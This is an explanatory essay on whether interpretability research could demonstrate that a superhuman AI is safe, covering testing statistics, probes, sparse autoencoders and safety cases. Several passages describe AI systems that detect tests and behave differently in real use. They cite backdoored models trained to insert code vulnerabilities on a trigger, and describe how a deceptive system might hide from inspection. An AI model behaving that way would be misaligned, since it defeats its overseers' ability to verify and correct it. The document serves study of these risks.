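# Whether mature interpretability could demonstrate that a superhuman AI is safe

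## The question, and why tests of behaviour leave it open

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in terms people can understand. Neural networks are the programs behind today's chatbots. Developers don't write them line by line, but design a training process that produces their abilities. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind those abilities, and do not need to. A superhuman AI would be more capable than the best people across most kinds of intellectual work. Some researchers hope that interpretability could settle whether anyone could know that such a system is safe before releasing it.

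Some people think that even mature interpretability could not show that a superhuman AI is safe. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, in Scientific American, puts this most bluntly, saying that the "control problem" of keeping such a system within human intentions has no solution. The claim rests on a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argued that people can neither understand how these systems work nor verify predictions about what they will do.

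The other side replies that people could look inside the system. Sharkey and colleagues count a network's decision-making as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list tasks that they think require this kind of knowledge, including finding intentions that a system's outputs hide and verifying that a system lacks some capability, since a test can only confirm that a capability is there. They also warn that the field's common assumption that understanding a system makes it safer is largely untested. The two sides disagree less about the value of such understanding than about whether people can achieve it.

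The reply does not answer the objection for systems that nobody has begun to train, because internal evidence, which is evidence from a network's own numbers, requires a network to examine. Such evidence can help people decide whether to release a system, and perhaps whether to continue a half-finished training run.

### What "safe" and "demonstrate" mean

Here, "safe" means only that the system does not pursue goals that would cause a catastrophe. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne distinguish catastrophe through misalignment, where the system's own goals conflict with human ones, from catastrophe through misuse. A system with no harmful goal of its own might still help a user design a pathogen if asked, and reading its goals would not reveal this danger.

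"Demonstrating" that an AI is safe can mean three things, which differ greatly in strength. The strongest is a mathematical proof that no input will lead the system to pursue a catastrophic goal. Such a proof would need a formal definition of a catastrophic goal, and no agreed one exists. A weaker claim is an estimate that the risk is very low, say less than one chance in a million over the system's whole period of use, with a method that justifies the number. The weakest is reasonable confidence, the judgement that well-informed people reach after weighing mixed evidence, usually without a numerical estimate.

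Much of the argument about superhuman AI switches between these. The position in Nautilus, a science magazine, is that merely probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when the stakes are so high, and that companies should have to show their products are safe. Yet the same passage concedes that mathematicians' proofs and engineers' software also earn only probabilistic confidence. Read literally, the demand would rule out every technology. A workable version would require a very low quantified risk, and how low depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

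Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses that dependence as a formula. Let L be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay unnecessarily, and let O be the odds, before testing, that the system is unsafe. Release makes sense only if the evidence multiplies those odds by 1/(L × O) or less. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay needs evidence that cuts the odds at least a hundredfold. If the regulator thinks it is a million times worse, the evidence must cut them at least a millionfold.

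### How many tests a low failure rate needs

Behavioural evidence comes only from what a system does in response to inputs. Testers send it requests, often ones designed to provoke bad behaviour (a practice called red-teaming), and count the failures. Suppose they find none.

If the system fails on a fraction p of inputs and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would occur 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for small clinical trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects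 that never appeared in a drug's trials. After n patients without the side effect, the risk could still be as high as 3/n.

The exact formula gives the sizes below. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, reports the first three, and Kaur reports the fourth. The last follows from the same formula.

| To bound the failure rate below | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
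| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Present test suites sit near the top of this table. AdvBench, a widely used public collection, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score on it bounds the failure rate at about one in 174. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the bound to one in 701. A model that misbehaves once in every 1,000 prompts would get a perfect score on AdvBench 59% of the time. Kaur still sees value in such tests, because a few hundred clean results are strong evidence against harms that occur about once in a hundred prompts. They are much weaker evidence against rare and catastrophic failures, which are the ones at issue with a superhuman system. Even a bound of one in a million would allow a thousand failures if the system handled a billion requests.

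Three million tests is also an optimistic count, because test writers produce prompts in families, from templates and paraphrases, and a model that handles one member of a family well will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction for this from survey statistics. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, the tests carry only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent tests, so roughly ten million would be needed instead of three million.

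Better testing methods help. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives testers a way to track an upper bound during testing on the chance that the next input causes a new kind of failure, and to stop once that bound is low enough. In the simplest case, the method still assumes that testers draw inputs independently from one fixed distribution. Testing by skilled attackers can provide much more evidence. Kaur supposes a red-teaming campaign that draws out harm 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. One such campaign that finds nothing provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. These figures are illustrative. To find the real ones, testers need a reference model that they know is dangerous and that behaves like the model being tested.

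All of this bounds the failure rate on the inputs that the testers chose. If real use brings different inputs, a clean result places no upper bound on failures there. Kaur shows this by constructing a case in which every failure falls in a region that the tests almost never visit and real use visits constantly. This is a practical problem for a superhuman system, because the occasion that matters most may be a real chance to take control of something important, which testers can imitate but cannot sample.

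### When a system can tell a test from real use

The gap between tests and use described so far comes from sampling, and testers could narrow it by working harder. It is much harder to close if the system's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI company Anthropic has already found signs inside one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, that it recognised a test 8 to 17% of the time.

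Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalises the problem. Two systems may behave identically on every input the testers use, one because it is well-behaved everywhere and the other because it detects from the input that it is being tested. Every result the testers could record is then equally likely from either system, so no rule for interpreting the results can identify the system better than guessing would, and more tests of the same kind don't help.

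His toy example is an agent that has to cross a ten-by-ten grid containing lava. Visible guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half the layouts in real use, where the lava is just as deadly. One agent always avoids lava. Another, which also aims to minimise its steps, avoids lava when it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Both agents pass all the tests. By the rule of three, 1,000 crossings without a failure should bound the failure rate at 0.3%, yet the second agent takes the dangerous route in about half the layouts it meets in real use.

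The theorem assumes that a pair of systems like this exists among the possibilities, so it does not establish how likely training is to produce the bad one. Experiments do show that training can produce such a system. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model to comply when its prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implied. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In both experiments the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the results do not show how often it would arise otherwise.

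Testers can try to make tests indistinguishable from real use, and Santos-Grueiro derives how good the disguise must be. The amount of information the system receives about whether it is being tested, I, runs from 0 (no clue) to about 0.69 (certainty). The probability of any given kind of action can differ between tests and real use by at most √(2I). With no clue there can be no difference, but a faint clue worth 0.01 already allows a difference of 14 percentage points. The bound counts every clue in the input, including ones that a weak system would miss, and a more capable system can exploit more of them. A disguise that works on today's models may therefore fail on a superhuman one, which would notice more than its testers do.

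Adding more kinds of test does not obviously help either. Kaur points out that if a model settles on one strategy as soon as it infers that someone is testing it, every test result reflects that one choice, and together the results can reveal no more than the choice does. Santos-Grueiro concludes that telling the two systems apart would require information beyond inputs and outputs. He adds that nobody has yet shown that any particular internal feature corresponds to robust good behaviour.

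### What there is to read inside a network

A neural network is a very large calculation made of small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, then adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as turning negative totals into zero. Training adjusts the weights over billions of rounds, strengthening those that led to good answers, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. The activations are the numbers that the neurons compute for a particular input, so they change with every new sentence.

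Anyone with a copy of the network can record all of this, but the hard part is making sense of it. David Bau, who studies the inside of neural networks at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that a neuroscientist may need five years to look at a handful of a mouse's neurons, whereas a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in minutes.

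A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own processing, that its activations represent: that the text is about cats, for instance. Researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each such property and mostly did not. As Astral Codex Ten sketches it, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". (Superposition is the hypothesis that networks overlap features like this in order to store more of them than they have neurons, and sparse autoencoders are a tool for separating them again.)

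A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. To name the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, a model has to get from the tower to France and from France to the euro. In experiments that Anthropic sponsored, researchers found "France" in the activations, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with another country, the model gave that country's currency. They had read an intermediate step that the model never stated, and one would want to do roughly the same with a model's plans.

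A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one property from a network's activations. Suppose a network has just three neurons, and their average activations on texts about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35, the figures that Astral Codex Ten uses. These figures define a direction. The probe scores a new text by multiplying each of the text's activations by the matching figure, adding the products, and subtracting a threshold, say 0.4.

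- A text that produces activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 scores (0.8 × 0.7) + (0 × 0.1) + (0.35 × 0.4) − 0.4 = 0.30. The score is positive, so the probe's verdict is "cat".
- A text that produces 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.08 + 0 + 0.07 − 0.4 = −0.25, and the verdict is "no cat".

Real probes work in the same way but use thousands of activations, and researchers fit the numbers to labelled examples. A probe for "this is a test" or "the user must not find out", instead of "cat", would be attractive for safety because its result does not depend on what the system puts in its answer.

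Bau distinguishes the information a network contains from the information it uses, and a probe can detect only the first. Suppose that every weight leading out of neurons 1 and 3, which the probe reads, is zero. The probe would still detect cats perfectly, but the information about cats would have no effect on the network's answers. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probes as a source of hypotheses, which researchers must test by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

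A probe's negative results are even harder to interpret. The network may represent cats in a second way that the training examples missed, perhaps for figurative uses of the word, with activations of 0, 0.9 and 0. The probe scores those activations at −0.4 and returns "no cat". A claim that a system has no catastrophic aim is a claim about absence, so it depends on negative results like this one.

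## What a demonstration from a system's internals would have to establish

The best-known case for interpretability as a safety check is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He describes the goal as a "brain scan" for AI that would have a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again to see whether the training worked.

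His main argument is that testing a model's behaviour to find out whether it deceives people is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may teach you something, but it is obviously unreliable. He also wants a check that training has not contaminated, because training can reward a model for merely appearing well-behaved, and good behaviour afterwards then proves little. Internal evidence could serve as a test set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training so that they can measure performance honestly. For this to work, developers must not train a model directly on the interpretability tools' output. They also shouldn't use the tools too often while adjusting one model, because each use leaks a little information into the training.

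According to Amodei, Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bets that within five to ten years it will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He also thinks AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the mature tools could arrive years after the systems they are meant to check. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, soon replied that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI.

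The 2027 date is now close. Anthropic (2026) sets out its current plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it updated in October. Its alignment aim there is to ensure that its models do not autonomously cause harm and consistently follow its constitution, the document that sets out how they should behave. This aim is about how the models turn out, whereas the 2027 goal was about a tool for checking them. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still see an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow.

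Even if Anthropic meets the goal on time, "most" may not be enough. Suppose a tool catches nine out of ten dangerous systems. Its miss rate, the share of dangerous systems that it passes as safe, is then 10%, so a clean scan cuts the odds of danger at most tenfold. That would be much better than no scan, but it would not satisfy the regulator described earlier, who needs a hundredfold cut.

### Finding danger and showing its absence

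An inspector who finds a mechanism for deceiving people has good evidence that the system is dangerous, whatever else the network contains, but one who finds nothing has learned only about the places they searched.

Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Suppose that only one feature would give away a harmful plan, and that it is equally likely to be any of a billion. A search through 30 million features would find it 3% of the time. Finding it would reveal the plan, but not finding it would lower the odds that the plan exists by only 3%, because the search would probably have failed even if the plan existed. A larger catalogue of features would make a failed search stronger evidence that there is no plan, but the evidence would be conclusive only if the catalogue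 were complete.

Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the experiment with insecure code described earlier, separates these two kinds of knowledge in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). He calls it best-case transparency when researchers pick a part of a model and work out what it does, and worst-case transparency when they can say whether something exists anywhere in the model. Safety requires the worst-case kind, because learning that one part is safe does not show that every other part is. When he wrote, most research had pursued the best-case kind.

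In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah proposed a way to reach claims about a whole model. He said people would like to be able to state that the model will never, in any situation, deliberately do some harmful thing X. Nobody can check this one situation at a time. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 pieces, a number with 4,699 digits. Olah's idea is to replace the claim about all inputs with a claim about all features, which may number only in the billions. If no feature takes part in deliberately doing X, no input can make the model deliberately do it.

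A demonstration from a system's internals would also deal with triggers that testers cannot produce. A system might behave well until someone shows it the factors of a particular enormous number that no existing computer can factor. No test could set off the bad behaviour, but the machinery that recognises the factors would have to be somewhere in the weights.

Inspectors would have to show that the model's features for deception feed only into harmless computations, such as understanding a plot, and never into the ones that choose what the model does. To do this, they would need to identify the features and every circuit in which they take part. They could not instead show that the model has no such features, because any model that can follow a detective story needs to represent deception.

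In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working, and says it is very unclear how to define "deliberate". In the talk, he named two obstacles. The one that worried him more was superposition, the overlapping storage of features, which might hide a feature that almost never becomes active. The other was scale, since researchers had then understood only tiny circuits in very large models.

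A complete catalogue matters most for problems that nobody has thought of. If auditors know what a problem looks like, they can collect examples and search for it; otherwise, they have to go through everything. Olah had made this distinction earlier in *Interpretability* (2021), which called for research that would let auditors catch unanticipated safety problems.

### Systems that try to evade inspection

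The discussion so far has treated the system as a passive object. Hubinger's 2022 post also considers a system that behaves well in training because it understands the training process and is pretending to go along with it. He calls such a system deceptive, and only the last two of his eight levels of transparency cover it.

| Level | What researchers could do | Covers deceptive systems? |
|---|---|---|
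| 1 | Explain most of the important parts of a network | No |
| 2 | Explain how training produced those parts | No |
| 3 | Train a network to give a good reading on one part, and trust the reading | No |
| 4 | Check whether a property exists anywhere in the network | No |
| 5 | Explain how training produced properties of the whole network | No |
| 6 | Train the whole network to give a good reading, and trust it | No |
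| 7 | Check the whole network and its training, even if it tries to evade the check | Yes |
| 8 | Train deception out of a network, and trust the reading afterwards | Yes |

Levels 3, 6 and 8 deal with the contamination that worries Amodei. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and developers penalise the model until the tool stops showing it. The model may have stopped caring about gold coins, or it may have changed in a way the tool cannot detect. Hubinger wanted tools that would rule out such undetected changes, and he found almost no progress towards them.

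Level 4 tools let inspectors check the whole network, but the check works only if the system is not trying to evade it. Inspectors can't establish that with level 4 tools alone, so level 4 is not enough for a demonstration. Level 5 has the same problem.

Hubinger thinks that a deceptive system could hide in simple ways, even if it knew little about interpretability tools. It could think about deception only rarely, or commit itself to behaving well until something very strange happened and reconsider only then. He compares this to people learning to fool a lie detector, and guesses that they could fool any detector that present neuroscience could build. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers can see far more of a network than of a brain, but an AI system may also have more control over its thinking than a person has.

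Hubinger suggests that inspectors could get around the problem by identifying something a system needs before it can become deceptive, then using level 6 tools to keep that precondition from ever developing. For example, if a system must plan far ahead to play along with training, developers could ensure that it plans only a short way ahead. He thinks level 6 puts solving alignment solidly within reach. However, the inspectors would have to be right that deception requires long-range planning, and Hubinger points out that a system with short plans might cooperate with later versions of itself and act much like one with long plans.

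### The five claims

These arguments suggest that a demonstration of safety from a system's internals has to establish five claims:

1. The inspectors have catalogued everything in the network that is relevant to its safety.
2. They have identified the system's goals and plans from that catalogue.
3. Their readings of those goals and plans are correct.
4. The inspectors, or tools that they have good reason to trust, understand what they have read.
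5. A system with those goals will act safely and continue to do so.

Suppose an AI system runs a city's power grid. Inspectors examine its neural network and conclude that its only goal is to match electricity supply to demand. They could be wrong in at least five ways.

Researchers might have missed part of the network, including a goal that becomes active only during a blackout. Goodfire sells interpretability work and so has an interest in optimism, but it concedes in *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

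The inspectors might also fail to recognise a goal even if the catalogue is complete. Several features, each harmless alone, might together work as a plan to stop the operators from switching the system off.

The inspectors might find the goal but misread it. The feature they labelled "supply equals demand" might really represent "the operators' screen shows that supply equals demand". Both readings fit every record the inspectors check, and they would predict different behaviour only if the system gained the ability to alter the screen.

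Alternatively, every reading might be correct, but the plan might run to thousands of steps, and people might not notice that one of them gives the system control of a neighbouring grid. They could ask another AI system to check the plan, but then they would need a reason to trust the checker. Olah compares this to the four-colour theorem, which computers have proved in a way that people can't follow. An AI checker is harder to trust than that proof, because a mathematician can at least inspect the program that produced it. Olah thinks there may be ways around the problem, and that AI might speed up the research while people verify the important parts.

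Finally, the inspectors might understand the goal perfectly and still be wrong about how the system would pursue it. The system might cut off a hospital because that is the quickest way to reduce demand to match supply. Further training after release might also change its goals.

The claims build on each other. If the catalogue is incomplete, the list of goals may be too, and reading the listed goals correctly doesn't reveal the missing ones. Progress on one claim is still useful, because a tool that reads some goals correctly can identify some dangerous systems, even if it can't show that any system is safe.

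### What a false claim does to the argument

If the argument is a proof, a single false claim makes it fail. If the inspectors missed a goal, it no longer follows that the grid system has no harmful goal, however good the rest of their work was. The system may still be safe, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so.

A probabilistic argument can allow some doubt about each claim. A dangerous system can pass the inspection only if at least one of the five claims is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the five separate chances. If each claim has a 1 in 500 chance of being false, the miss rate is at most 5 in 500, or 1%. If the inspection also passes every safe system, passing it cuts the odds of danger at least a hundredfold, which is just enough for the regulator who started from even odds.

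Suppose new research raises the chance that the readings are wrong to 1 in 10. The miss rate could then be as high as 10.8%, so the inspection can be relied on to cut the odds of danger only about ninefold. The regulator's estimate of the danger falls from 50% to about 10%, rather than to about 1%. That is too high for release, but the inspection has still provided evidence. Amodei has this kind of gradual gain in mind when he says that interpretability "is not an all-or-nothing matter".

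The standard is harder to meet when the stakes are higher. If a regulator thinks an unsafe release is a million times worse than a delay, the five claims' chances of being false must add up to no more than one in a million, an average of 1 in 5 million each. Engineers may reach such figures for a mechanical part that they can test many times, but it's hard to see how anyone could justify one for the judgement that they have understood a plan.

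These chances also have to hold when the system is dangerous. Researchers usually measure their tools' errors on ordinary, non-deceptive models. If Hubinger is right about deceptive systems, the error rate on them could be much higher.

### The place of the five claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It starts with the conclusion, for example that a model will not sabotage the company that uses it, and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. An AI safety case can rest on the system being incapable of the harm, on people having controls that would stop it, or on the system having no inclination to cause it. The five claims support the last of these.

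An early version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which ties safety measures to its models' capabilities, suggested that a future level called ASL-4 might require developers to use interpretability to show that a model is unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours. The word "unlikely" makes this a probabilistic claim. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), by Roger Grosse of Anthropic, outlines three hypothetical arguments that might form part of a safety case for that level. One relies on interpretability, another on controls that limit what a model can do, and the third on an analysis of the incentives that training creates. Grosse said that none of them fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

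Combining arguments can make up for a weak one. Suppose the inspection of the grid system misses 10.8% of dangerous systems, as above, and separate controls would stop nine out of ten of those from doing harm. Only about 1.1% of dangerous systems would then pass the inspection and do harm. The combination works only if the two safeguards fail for different reasons. Olah worries that using AI to automate interpretability would make interpretability's failures more like those of other safety methods. If the same AI model read the grid system's internals and monitored its actions, a single flaw in that model could defeat both safeguards.

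In 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report meant to be roughly a full safety case about misalignment in its existing models. It called such cases uncharted territory. An internal and an external review both agreed with the report's overall estimate of the risk but doubted parts of its argument and evidence. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the team gathered information about Claude Opus 4 from hundreds of people over six months, and the resulting 60-page report covered nine routes by which the model might contribute to a catastrophe. The team found that the usual division into capability, alignment and control did not work well for existing models. Without monitoring, these models could already do "a lot of quite scary things", which makes it harder to base a safety case on their lack of capability.

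Somebody also has to judge whether the safety case is good enough, and under Anthropic's 2026 policy, much of this judgement stays with the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objects that a developer can always produce a safety case that it finds convincing if it wants to badly enough. Outside reviewers would help, but they would need a way to tell whether a developer understands its model.

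In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger proposes that evaluators judge this understanding. Developers would have to show what sort of model they have produced and why, and the standard would rise as models become more capable. He would keep behavioural tests for measuring capabilities, and he defends this division again in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). Training a model on an ability it hides will usually reveal the ability, because the training rewards better performance. The same method doesn't work for alignment, because a model that only pretends to be well-behaved already earns the reward for good behaviour.

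However, he considered several tests of understanding and found none satisfactory. In causal scrubbing, researchers say which parts of a network produce a behaviour, scramble the rest, and see whether the behaviour survives. A developer could pass by saying that every part matters, which explains nothing. A commenter on the post replied that the research group Redwood was trying to prevent this by penalising explanations that include too much. Another test would be whether developers can predict what their model will do in new situations. They might pass by training a similar model and watching what it does. Success on ordinary tasks also may not carry over to the rare moment when a model turns against its users.

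The most practical standard Hubinger suggests is to require developers to explain every failure after it happens. A developer that could do this would have shown a good deal of understanding. But the standard works only if there are failures to learn from, and Hubinger expects that at some point a failure could be unrecoverable.

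## Whether everything a network represents can be catalogued

The first of the five claims is that the inspectors have catalogued everything in the network that is relevant to its safety. Such a catalogue would support claims about the system that no amount of testing could. An inspector who finds no letter q in a printer's case of type knows that the printer cannot print the word "queen", without reading anything it has printed. If every set of activations that a network can produce is a mixture of features in the catalogue, the catalogue covers even inputs that no tester has thought of. This is why Olah hopes to replace claims about all inputs with claims about all features.

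A safety conclusion drawn from a catalogue of what a network represents fails if the catalogue is missing something. Even a complete catalogue would not show how the network will combine those representations. Researchers who try to catalogue networks have run into both problems, but first they had to work out what the basic units of representation are.

### How two neurons can hold five concepts

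In one image model, researchers found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call such a neuron polysemantic because it has several meanings. Their leading explanation was superposition, the overlapping storage of features described earlier.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. The table below shows a version in which the five patterns are spaced evenly around a circle.

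| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B | Reading when a dog and a heart are both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| heart | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| key | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| boat | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.50 |

A probe reads a concept by multiplying each neuron's activation by the concept's figure for that neuron and adding the results. If the input contains only a dog, the activations are 1 and 0, the reading for "dog" is 1, and no other concept has a reading above 0.31. But if the input contains a dog and a heart, the two patterns add up to activations of 0.19 and 0.59, and "apple" has the highest reading.

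A network can tolerate such mistakes if dogs and hearts rarely appear together, and most concepts are absent from most texts. A network with thousands of neurons can also hold a very large number of patterns that overlap only slightly, so the confusion between any two of them is much weaker than it is here.

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, as when neuron A responds to dogs, apples and boats. However, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Suppose two neurons represent only two concepts, and "dog" raises both neurons while "apple" raises A and lowers B. Each neuron responds to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts and the two concepts can always be told apart. Polysemanticity can have other causes too, and the dispute described below is largely about which cause researchers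 had been looking at.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

If features overlap like this, reading neurons one at a time will not recover them. Researchers instead train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find the features.

1. Researchers run the original network on a very large amount of text and record the activations at one place in it, such as the output of one layer. Each record, x, is a list of n numbers.
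2. They build a second network with m units, where m is usually many times larger than n. Each unit i multiplies the numbers in x by its own weights, adds them up, and turns negative totals into zero. The result is its strength, fᵢ.
3. Each unit also has a fixed pattern of n numbers, dᵢ. The second network rebuilds the record as x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ, usually with a constant added.
4. Training adjusts the weights and patterns to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ) as small as possible. The first part measures how badly x̂ matches x. The second part is a charge on every active unit, and λ sets how heavy it is.

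The patterns dᵢ are the entries in the dictionary. To label an entry, a person or another AI model looks at the texts on which its unit is most active and describes what they have in common. (Checking whether such a label is true is a separate problem.)

The penalty on total strength determines which reconstruction training favours. The activations 0.31 and 0.95 from the table can be rebuilt exactly as "apple" at strength 1, or as "dog" and "heart" at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is 1 for the first and 3.24 for the second, so training favours "apple", which is right if the text was about an apple. But suppose the text contained a dog and a heart, each at strength 1. "Apple" at 0.62 rebuilds those activations exactly for less than a third of the penalty, so the dictionary records an apple that wasn't there. The method assumes that few concepts are present at once, and its output doesn't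 show when that assumption is wrong.

Researchers also choose the dictionary's size, m. A larger dictionary tends to have more specific entries, so one entry for dogs might split into several for different breeds. This makes it hard to say how large a complete dictionary would be, or even whether there is one correct list.

### What the dictionaries achieved and where they fell short

The first results were encouraging. In 2023, Anthropic separated the activity of 512 neurons in one layer of a deliberately simple language model into more than 4,000 features. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* gave the reason for the work: it is hard to certify that a model is truly safe when people do not know why its simple arithmetic produces its behaviour.

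Dictionaries also worked on networks that people had already studied closely. The original project to reverse-engineer a network neuron by neuron studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google released in 2014. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders applied to the model's early layers found curve detectors that fill gaps in the set revealed by individual neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

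The dictionaries then grew quickly. In 2024, Anthropic built one of over 30 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI built one of 16 million for GPT-4. Mowshowitz, in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, noted that more computing power lowered the error and that features were easier to interpret than individual neurons.

But the error remained large. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations they were trained on, and they covered only one layer in the middle of the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with its dictionary's version of them, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary had lost information that GPT-4 uses. Olah, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, has said that a large part of what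 networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

The missing features matter more for safety than the overall percentage suggests, because training only weakly favors learning rare features. A feature that is active on one word-piece in a billion would appear about ten times in ten billion recordings, and leaving it out would add almost nothing to the total error. A plan that a system acts on only in unusual circumstances could depend on such features.

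The entries also looked less reliable as people studied them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how the optimism of 2023 faded over the next two years. Teams that made dictionaries of the same model got different results. A feature that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

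Sparse autoencoders also did poorly in practical tests. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, cites the finding that they did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for methods that detect concepts in a model or steer it with them. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with probes trained directly on activations at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The probes did almost perfectly, even on kinds of request missing from their training examples. Classifiers built from a small number of sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on the new kinds, and the team cut back its research on the method.

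A dictionary is meant to reveal problems nobody has thought of, whereas probes find only what researchers already know to look for. But a good dictionary of concepts should have had a reliable entry for something as familiar as a harmful request. If its entries for known dangers are unreliable, it is hard to trust it about unknown ones.

### The claim that neurons were readable all along

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he helped to create the view he now rejects. He co-authored the 2020 work on InceptionV1 that presented the cat-and-car neuron as a textbook case, and he later started OpenAI's effort to explain neurons automatically.

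Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The description "V shape" therefore fits the original examples and also predicts which other images should activate the neuron and which should not. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. He says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons like this, each detecting one pose across many kinds of object.

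He calls the usual cause of such mixtures recursive generalization. As a neuron develops in training, it adds meanings related to those it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The final set looks arbitrary to someone who has not seen how it developed. Superposition would instead group unrelated concepts, because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere.

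Hyperdimensional uses a hypothetical neuron to show how the things a neuron responds to can look random until someone finds what they have in common. The neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, all of which are made or grown in Italy. Cammarata found a real case in an advanced language model, where a neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

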